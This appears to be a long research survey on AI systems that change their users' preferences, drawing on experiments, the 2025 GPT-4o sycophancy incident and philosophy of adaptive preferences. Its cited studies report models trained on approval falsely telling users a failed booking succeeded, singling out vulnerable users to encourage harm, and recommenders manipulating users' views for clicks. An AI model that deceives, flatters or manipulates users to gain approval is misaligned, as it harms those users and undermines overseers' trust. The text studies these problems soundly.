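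All these results assume that the designers know every reward function and how each action changes it, so better measurement of what people want would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a society, with θ standing for its combined preferences. They do not develop that version, which would need a rule for combining preferences as well as a rule for choosing between earlier and later ones.

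### Removing the incentive from the causal graph

Another approach leaves open which preferences are best and tries to stop the system from gaining by changing them. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which have nodes for the system's decision, its score and other facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out from such a graph what a system may have an incentive to observe or control. When there is a single decision, the graph allows an incentive to control a fact exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that fact to the score. For a chatbot trained on ratings, one such chain runs from its answer through the user's opinions to the rating.

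In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed cutting that chain during training. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects along every path except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate the score, the designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default action and use those values instead of the real ones.

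In the simplest illustration of a path-specific objective, a robot has to run an errand before an ice cream melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push the person into the river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate each score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, because it still responds to the actual situation.

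A path-specific objective removes the gain from deliberately influencing people's preferences, but those preferences can still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if undirected action is unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only when the state is stable. If the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise that user, a recommender that picks interesting articles will radicalise the user even though it has no incentive to do so. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, though more slowly.

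Derek's case shows the same gap. If the designers hold his ambition fixed when they calculate the score, encouraging him to write still scores well, and he still comes to hate poetry. The method removes what Farquhar and colleagues call a control incentive, but it may not remove an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it, because their definition counts side effects.

The method also needs information that may be unavailable. Designers must draw the right causal graph and observe psychological states such as beliefs. Beyond a single step, they generally cannot identify the required effects from experiments without further assumptions, so they would need to simulate how people would have changed. Someone must also decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

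### What training on approval has done to language models

Most experiments on language models have studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correction. Sycophancy can occur without reference influence. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan has adapted to the user's wishes and may leave them unchanged. If the user would otherwise have given up the plan, the chatbot has reference influence, and the result resembles lock-in. The experiments below measured how models behaved, so they show what approval rewards more clearly than what happens to people's goals.

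Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

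The model learned different behaviors depending on what the simulated users rewarded. In a therapy setting, users wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage these acts. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. When a booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In that case, the model gave users false information, like a false sensor reading, without changing their goal of getting tickets.

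The closest parallel to Bob came from simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice feels good immediately and that the user credits the chatbot.

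Their experiment with rare vulnerable users depends less on that assumption. In the therapy setting, they made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

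Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking case, however, this filtering stopped the lies, but training then favoured trying to change the users' goal. The model discouraged them from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

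The ratings came from simulations, so the study does not show how often real users would reward such answers. It also did not test the theorem about long horizons. Most conversations lasted one or two steps, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. But the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

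A real product, OpenAI's ChatGPT, showed a milder version of this behavior in late April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

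OpenAI failed to catch the problem before the release. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive signals. An approval score cannot reveal a fault that itself raises approval. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This matches the clickbait example, in which the immediate score rises before the harm appears.

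In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on approval should increase sycophancy. They use a standard model of training, in which each possible answer starts with the probability the original model gave it. Training multiplies that probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. They prove that, under this model, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting answers.

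Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting it. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement from 50 to 73 per cent, and training with β = 2 raises it to 88 per cent. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore become a strong bias in behaviour. A model that rarely agrees with the claim before training has some protection, since with β = 1 a starting rate of 1 per cent rises only to 2.7 per cent.

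Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising, so that training otherwise changes as little as possible. They define sycophancy in terms of false beliefs, which the right answer can correct. This definition is less useful for tastes and political aims, where no fact determines what the user should want.

The argument also depends on whether human ratings are biased toward agreement, and the evidence for that is weaker than is usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections in which people had chosen between answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement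 was often strongest where the user was right.

The averages don't show how much the datasets differ in the cases that matter most, when users make invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like better. It was −2.3 points, a slight preference for disagreement, in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. By Shapira and colleagues' result, a reward learned from the Chatbot Arena judgements would tend to increase sycophancy in such cases, while one learned from Community Alignment would not. How developers collect approval may therefore matter as much as whether they train on it.

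Approval can also come from another model, which developers often use to grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether criteria such as empathy and social harmony could reward agreement. They selected values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model using criteria that either emphasised those values or played them down. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised them. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

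The largest effect they measured without further training came from personal information. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona belonged to someone else, whereas long analytical text slightly lowered it. Profiles and remembered conversations give a chatbot the kind of background that the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to use to identify vulnerable users.

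## When a changed goal is still the controller's own

If a system changes what people want and then supplies it, its users will be satisfied, and its makers may cite that satisfaction as proof that it serves them well. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith rejected a similar defence of consumer industry in 1958. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, so a want can matter even if someone else produced it. Both were partly right, since a teacher, a novelist and a conspiracy theorist can all change someone's goals, but few people would say that all three take away that person's control.

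### Wants that production creates

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued against the belief that a rich country still urgently needs more goods. His premise was that an urgent want must originate with the person who has it. But in a rich society, he argued, production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively when producers advertise. So nobody can defend production by pointing to those wants. A society that produces more may be no better off, because its wants have grown along with its goods.

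To illustrate this, Galbraith imagined a man whose demons give him a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him the goods makes sense if the demons simply arrive, but he might do better with fewer demons if he raised them himself and they grow more demanding as he tries to satisfy them. Galbraith also described a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town's doctor keeps the beds full by running people over.

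The argument mixes two claims. The broad one is that a want has little weight unless it began with the person, and the narrow one is that satisfying a want does not count in favor of the process that created it. Galbraith himself accepted that a want could have a bizarre or even immoral origin and still deserve satisfaction, which is consistent only with the narrow claim.

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Hayek attacked the broad claim. He wrote that the only innate wants are probably those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted literature before somebody produced it, and schools deliberately teach children to like it. If wants that began with a producer were worthless, then the wants for music, painting and the novels of Jane Austen would be worthless too.

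Hayek also distinguished influencing what consumers want from determining it. Every producer tries to shape what consumers want, but so do its rivals, and people also learn from one another. The consumer can still choose among the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

Hayek's example of literature refutes the broad claim, but a weaker form of the narrow claim still holds. Readers' enjoyment of novels does not by itself show that it was good to give them that taste, although a defender can offer other reasons, such as what readers learn about other people. Similarly, if a controlled system changed its controller's goal, a small gap between the goal and the result is not evidence that the system served its controller well or badly.

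Hayek's point about rivalry leaves a larger gap, because he wrote about particular producers while Galbraith wrote about production as a whole. Each of ten carmakers may fail to determine which car a family buys, but together they may persuade the family that it needs one. Competition does not remove an influence that all the competitors share. If every chatbot company trained its models on approval, users could not escape the effect by switching between them. Hayek's safeguards also weaken when a single system selects most of what someone sees and nobody else sees the same selection.

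### Adapted wants and power over wants

A goal can also change without persuasion. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because he expects never to eat them, yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster calls wants formed this way *adaptive preferences*, and asks why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies them.

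Adaptation means a controlled system can change its controller's goal merely by being hard to control. The owner of the cold house may have come to want 17 degrees for this reason. Likewise, people who believe nobody can slow AI development may stop wanting to slow it, and they would then say in a survey that they are content.

Giving up an impossible goal can also be sensible. A runner who loses a leg may set out to become a keen swimmer. Elster calls this character planning and does not regard it as a problem. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for the difference between this runner and the fox. Both changes have causes, so having a cause cannot be the difference. The fox's change is unconscious, but that cannot be the difference either, because people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and those wants do not threaten their autonomy.

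Colburn answers that the fox is under *covert influence*, meaning that the true explanation of his preference holds only while he is unaware of it. The fox cannot think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason, but the runner can carry on swimming while knowing that being unable to run was the reason for starting.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the powerful can shape what people want, so that no grievance arises. He called this "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013). Robert Dahl had earlier measured power by who wins open disputes, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added the power to keep a grievance off the agenda.

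If Lukes is right, peace between a public and an industry does not show that the public is in charge. But his view is hard to test, because anyone who says the public's contentment is manufactured needs other evidence of what people would otherwise want. The political scientist James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom, also objected that dominated people often only pretend to accept their position, and dissent in private. In that case, power has changed what they say in public but not their goals.

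### Five tests and three cases

Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several tests for whether a changed goal still belongs to the person who has it. Three cases with fairly uncontroversial answers help compare them. In the first, a five-year-old girl who would rather play learns to read at school and grows up loving novels. In the second, a recommender turns Bob, the user in Carroll and colleagues' example, into a conspiracy theorist. In the third, a slaveholding society comes to believe that slavery is wrong. A good test should count the changed goals of the girl and the society as their own, but not Bob's.

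The case of slavery is also a reason not to treat all reference influence as a loss of control. The law controlled enslaved people, but their escapes, revolts and published testimony helped change what free people wanted from it. Almost nobody now regrets that this controlled group helped change its controllers' goals.

| Test | Learning to read | Joining a conspiracy theory | Turning against slavery |
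|---|---|---|---|
| Prior endorsement | Fails if the child would rather play | Fails | Fails if slaveholders judge, passes if enslaved people do |
| Later endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No-influence baseline | Fails | Fails, unless Bob would have converted anyway | Fails |
| Second-order preferences | Unclear, since a small child has few | Fails, unless Bob wanted to become more suspicious | Depends on what kind of people slaveholders want to be |
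| Quality of the process | Passes, except that school is compulsory | Fails if the videos deceive him | Passes for argument and testimony, fails for force |

### Approval before and after the change

Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change their values. The blog post *choosing for changing selves i* asks whether they should decide by their current values, their future values, or something else. The first two options correspond to the tests of prior and later endorsement.

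Under prior endorsement, a change is legitimate if the person would have approved of it beforehand. By this test, the change in Bob is rightly illegitimate, because he hated conspiracy theories. The test is harder to apply to a child who cannot read, because she has little idea what she would be accepting or refusing. A slaveholding society would have rejected abolition if only slaveholders had a say, so the result also depends on who counts as a member. A bad change can also pass the test. If Bob had asked the recommender to show him what the newspapers hide, he would have approved in advance of much of what followed.

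Advance approval can also bind people too tightly. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Refusing her might be reasonable the next evening, but it would be much harder to defend ten years later if she had thought carefully about her health and changed her mind.

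The test of later endorsement has the opposite fault, because any influence that changes the standard people judge it by can pass. The person who learned to read is glad she did, and people in the society that abolished slavery are glad it did, but Bob is also glad of his conversion. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with her bad diet.

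Later regret is therefore stronger evidence than later approval, because it appears in spite of the influence. It isn't conclusive, since people can regret a choice that was right. Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out Bob's case, but also the cases of the child who wanted to play and the slaveholders who did not want to change.

### Comparison with the no-influence baseline

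The baseline test shows whether a system changed someone's goals, but not whether the change was bad. Few children would learn to read if nobody taught them, so a child who is taught ends up far from her baseline. The slaveholding society might have kept slavery longer without campaigners and testimony. Bob fails the test too, unless his friends would have converted him anyway. In that case the recommender is not responsible, though Bob is just as badly misinformed.

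Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make a related criticism of designs that penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from a baseline. Some users welcome the change, and analysing what caused it is not enough to distinguish them from users who would object. A person who uses a recommender to develop an interest in opera may want the shift that the penalty discourages.

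Goals also shift when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and how much they drank. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Across three to five sessions over up to two weeks, participants changed their answers to these repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

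Some participants seemed to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. Others' answers varied in ways that looked random, which could be due to tiredness or inattention. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow a genuine change of moral view and ignore noise, but that people's choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, so they may understate how much people's answers vary. Anyone comparing a user's goals before and after using a chatbot would first need to know how much that person's answers vary without it.

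### What people want to want

A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. Philosophers call the wish a *second-order preference*, meaning a preference about another preference. Ashton and Franklin call it a meta-preference and distinguish it from two similar attitudes. The first is about what a person would like to want in future. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. The second is about how a preference changes. Someone may be happy to learn to like mushrooms by tasting them, but not by hypnosis.

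Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask for permission before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. This is better than requiring users to endorse a particular outcome beforehand, because people can agree to a way of changing without knowing where it will lead, as an adult does by signing up for a reading class. A five-year-old may have no view about how her tastes should develop, so parents and teachers have to decide for her.

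Whether Bob's changed goal is still his own depends on what he wanted to become. If he wanted to base his beliefs on good evidence, the misleading videos went against that wish, but if he admired people who distrust every official account, the recommender helped him become one. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the ordinary preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable, but leave open how easy they would be to change.

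It is also unclear why a second-order preference should prevail. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance. Under the test, her wish to obey prevails, even though it is the part of her that her upbringing did most to create.

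Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a similar case. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that a better boy would turn him in. His sympathy for Jim is a first-order feeling, and his conscience consists of rules he learned in a slaveholding town. If he had changed his feelings to match his conscience, he would have passed the second-order test and betrayed Jim.

### How the change came about

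The remaining test concerns the process that led to the change. The researcher Nora Ammann defends a version of it in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI can increasingly affect how they change. Designers must therefore keep AI from causing illegitimate changes and from blocking legitimate ones. Ammann looks at the process because a change of values also changes the standard for judging the result.

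Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so that taste cannot be why Daniel's change seems acceptable and Elsa's does not. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it at any point. Finley's case falls between the other two.

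Bob may have begun like Finley, but if he then spends every evening seeking out more material, he directs his own conversion as much as Daniel did. He differs from Daniel in that the videos misled him, so a test of the process needs a standard of evidence in addition to self-direction, such as whether he could find the facts that count against the theory.

Colburn's idea of covert influence covers some kinds of manipulation. One of his examples is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, so that people leave wanting ice cream without knowing why. If they learn about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but they now need another reason to want it. Bob, in contrast, may know that an algorithm chose the videos to keep him watching and still find the evidence in them convincing. Colburn claims that covert influence removes a person's independence, but he leaves open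 whether being free of it is enough to make someone independent.

The child learning to read passes the covert-influence test easily, because a teacher can explain every exercise and its purpose and the lesson will still work. But she isn't free to leave school, so she doesn't fully meet Ammann's condition. Ammann calls the account provisional and proposes also testing it on parenting and education.

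For a whole society, the process includes who can object and whether anyone has to listen. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that dissent is the distinctive form of feedback in modern democracies. Through dissent, a government can learn that a law needs amendment or repeal, even when the law is working as intended. Opponents of slavery supplied this feedback, but most slaveholding societies barred enslaved people, who had the strongest objections, from voting and often from testifying in court.

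Researchers can measure some features of a good process, as in deliberative polls, which survey people again after they have read balanced material and discussed it. But the quality of the process does not determine whether the conclusion is right. If somebody secretly put a drug in the water that made every slaveholder hate slavery, the result would be welcome, but the method would still count as manipulation under the test.

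### Using several tests at once

Each test fails somewhere, so a designer might combine them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, does this in a mathematical model of a person whose preferences and beliefs change as they use an AI system. The model treats preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, subject to five requirements:

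- It must limit conflict between the person's layers of preference.
- The person must broadly approve of the result at the end.
- Its influence must stay within set limits.
- It must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The requirement on factual errors protects Bob the most, because it rules out misleading videos even if he later approves of them. It helps less with slavery because it applies only to questions of fact. It would permit a system to correct false claims about enslaved people, but it would not settle whether one person may own another.

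The limit on influence is more precise, and it depends heavily on the baseline. At each step, the designers measure the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and those under some baseline policy. The sum of these gaps over time must stay within a budget. Suppose they measure the girl's love of books on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system permanently raises it by 0.1 above the baseline. If the budget is 2 and they check every week, the total exceeds the budget in the twenty-first week, although her tastes have not changed since the first. Over a long enough period, any lasting change breaks the limit, even a small or welcome one.

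Designers can avoid this by choosing a different baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. If a tutor would have given the girl the same love of books, the gap is zero. But choosing this baseline means assuming that a tutor's influence is acceptable, which is much of what the test was supposed to establish. The comparison also uses averages, so it can miss a system that is equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right.

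The limit on inner conflict causes more trouble in the case of slavery. An abolitionist who argues that slavery contradicts a slaveholder's religion works by creating a conflict between the slaveholder's values and his income, and the model penalizes that conflict. The designers could permit more conflict, but *Constructive Alignment* does not specify how much. It suggests several ways to measure conflict, such as how differently the layers would rank the same options, but does not choose one. It presents the framework as a starting point and reports no trial of it.

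### Protecting goals without freezing mistakes

The case of slavery also provides the best argument against protecting existing goals at all. Suppose a powerful AI had served the British public in 1750 and had avoided changing what people wanted. It would have helped them run the slave trade more efficiently. Present goals probably contain errors too, and people may not recognise them any more than most Britons did then. A rule against influencing people's goals would protect those errors. *Constructive Alignment* accepts part of this objection, saying that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences encode discrimination, addiction or violence.

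*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse, so developers should not train AI to satisfy those preferences in aggregate. Under its proposal, AI would aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and different cultures could still make their own choices about conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values.

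Slavery is a difficult case for this proposal as well. Honesty and accuracy would have helped the abolitionists, but slavery was legal. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help someone escape. If lawfulness means obeying the law in force, an AI with these limits would have had to refuse to help Jim escape. If it means obeying only just laws, somebody has to decide which laws are just.

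Anyone who wants AI to correct the public's moral errors faces the same question. An AI able to turn the public of 1750 against slavery could also have turned it against abolition, and its makers would have chosen which. Many slaveholders thought they were improving other people's morals. Developers with this power would have the kind of control over people's wants that Lukes described, and if they were wrong, the public might no longer want to correct them.

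A better reply is to protect people's ability to revise their goals rather than the goals they currently hold. Deutsch ranked this ability highest among a government's purposes. On this view, an AI in 1750 could have given people accurate accounts of the slave ships and made it easier for enslaved people to be heard. It should not have manipulated anyone into supporting or opposing slavery, or suppressed the debate. Ammann's account supports this reply because it treats blocking legitimate change as a harm in its own right.

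Ammann also explains how AI could block such change without anyone intending it. The explanation builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people who adopt a simple measure of what they value stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Suppose a firm uses AI to sort job applications by its written criteria. A human recruiter might come across an unusual applicant, realise the firm had overlooked a valuable quality, and change the criteria. The AI would pass over that applicant, so the firm would never learn that its criteria were incomplete. A better sorting system makes the problem worse because it lets fewer exceptions through.

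Protecting the capacity for revision still has a drawback. Parliament did not abolish the British slave trade until 1807, and it allowed slavery itself to continue in most of the empire until the 1830s. Enslaved people suffered during that delay, and they had no vote on how long it should last.

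## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories was an invented example, but real recommender systems do select much of what people watch, read and buy. Researchers can test the effects of these systems by changing what some users see and comparing them with other users. In such experiments, changing people's feeds has altered their feelings within days and some of their political opinions within weeks. The evidence that feeds change what people want is weaker.

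### The loop and the user's place in it

A recommender picks a few items from a large pool and shows them to a user, who clicks on some of them. The system treats the clicks as evidence of what the user likes. But seeing the items may also change what the user likes, and so change the next clicks. When developers train a new version of the system on those later clicks, it selects items to match the changed tastes.

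The user is a controller in this loop. The reference value is the user's idea of a good feed, the sensor is the user's impression of what appears, and the actions include clicking, skipping, following an account and leaving. Someone who tires of football and stops clicking on it is correcting the feed, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

But users are weak controllers. They see only what the system selects, so they cannot compare it with what the system leaves out. Their instructions are also crude. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, point out that recommenders count a video stopped halfway, or a song played twice, as a rating. The platform also has its own reference values, such as time spent on the site, and can change the ranking at any time.

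Rakova and Chowdhury compared the loop with supervisory control, in which a person programs and monitors an automatic system, such as one in an aircraft, and sometimes overrides it. They found that either the user or the recommender could take the supervisor's place in the diagram. They also proposed a measure called the *barrier to exit*, which estimates how much effort a user must make before the system detects that their preference has changed. For example, a new parent who no longer likes horror films might have to skip as few as five of them or as many as five hundred.

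### Simulated users

Between 2019 and 2022, four groups of researchers simulated this loop. All four assumed that exposure changes preferences, then studied how different recommenders behaved under that assumption.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines when a user's interests would move without limit from where they began, which it calls degeneracy. In the simplest version, the user's interest m in an item becomes (1 + k)m each time the system shows it. After a hundred showings, an interest of 1 grows to about 7 if k is 0.02 and shrinks to about 0.13 if k is −0.02. The direction of change depends on whether repetition makes the user keener or bored, and the recommender can only speed the change up or slow it down.

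They also proved a result for interests that vary randomly. Suppose each change in interest has a maximum size, and that very strong interests tend to grow and very strong dislikes tend to deepen, by at least some fixed amount on average. If the system keeps showing the item forever, the user's interest will almost certainly move to one extreme and stay there.

In Jiang and colleagues' main simulation, a recommender showed one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. For about half the items, clicking on an item slightly increased the user's interest in it, and ignoring it slightly reduced that interest. For the rest, the effects were reversed, as when people tire of a song. The researchers compared five recommenders. One picked at random, two used common methods of learning from clicks, one was given the user's exact interests, and one was given the items that would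 change those interests fastest. All except the random one quickly narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

The recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than the two that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness to its choices sped up the drift, because it uncovered items with a stronger effect on the user's interests. More randomness slowed the drift. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that the system did not have to show any item too often. Even then, the two recommenders with perfect knowledge pushed interests to extremes.

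Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly and that their model treats users and items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this independence assumption contradicts how collaborative filtering works. This method, which most large recommenders use in some form, suggests items that similar users liked. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) builds on the same simulation to examine whether such systems reduce the variety of what people see over time.

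Data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, leave it unclear whether recommenders narrow their users' tastes. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis in which both the films recommended to users and the films they chose became less varied over time. But Rakova and Chowdhury report from the same analysis that people who followed the recommendations saw slightly more varied films than people who did not. Tastes may narrow even without a recommender, and this one may have slowed the narrowing. Rakova and Chowdhury add that the comparison left out everyone who followed the recommendations only some of the time.

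In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a system changing its own future data, as when a recommender scored on predicting clicks makes its users easier to predict. An incentive to do this can exist but stay hidden, because the training method gives the system no way to learn from it. They studied how a routine change in training could lead a system to exploit this influence.

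In one test, a program played repeatedly against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its immediate score, so it should have refused to cooperate. With the simplest training, it almost always refused. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs then often cooperated, although the scoring had not changed, because copies that had cooperated on the previous step were collecting the benefit when the selection took place.

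The same method had a similar effect in a toy news service. Each article increased its reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically only one type remained. This change in the mix didn't require anyone to change their mind, because the other readers had left. Shifting baselines also involve a change in who is present, as one generation replaces another.

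Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between separate copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) observed in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that most platforms do not use population-based training for their recommenders. Their simulation, first circulated in 2021, instead used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received one point per click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side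 made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

The system learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. For the strong left user, each right-wing article reduced expected clicks by 0.3. If eight of them had raised the user's click rate to the limit, the system would have lost 2.4 clicks and gained 5.25 over the next fifteen articles. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training, but not on centrists, because nothing it showed them would make them click more.

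But a much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. Manipulation therefore added little reward in this setting, yet repeated training kept producing it. The result also depends on exposure to opposing views making people more partisan. According to Piccardi and colleagues, whose own trial is described below, field experiments that increased such exposure have found both more polarisation and less. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) extended the idea to recommenders deliberately rewarded for manipulating users, but stated that the work was not meant to prove that this happens now.

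Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect such effects before a recommender is released. They trained a model on records of what past users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compared the prediction with "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust. These included no change at all and the change that would occur under a random feed, which they used to approximate having no influence on users.

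They tested this on simulated users, whose real preferences they knew. The table shows how well the items users chose under each recommender matched the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
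| Plans over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over many steps, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

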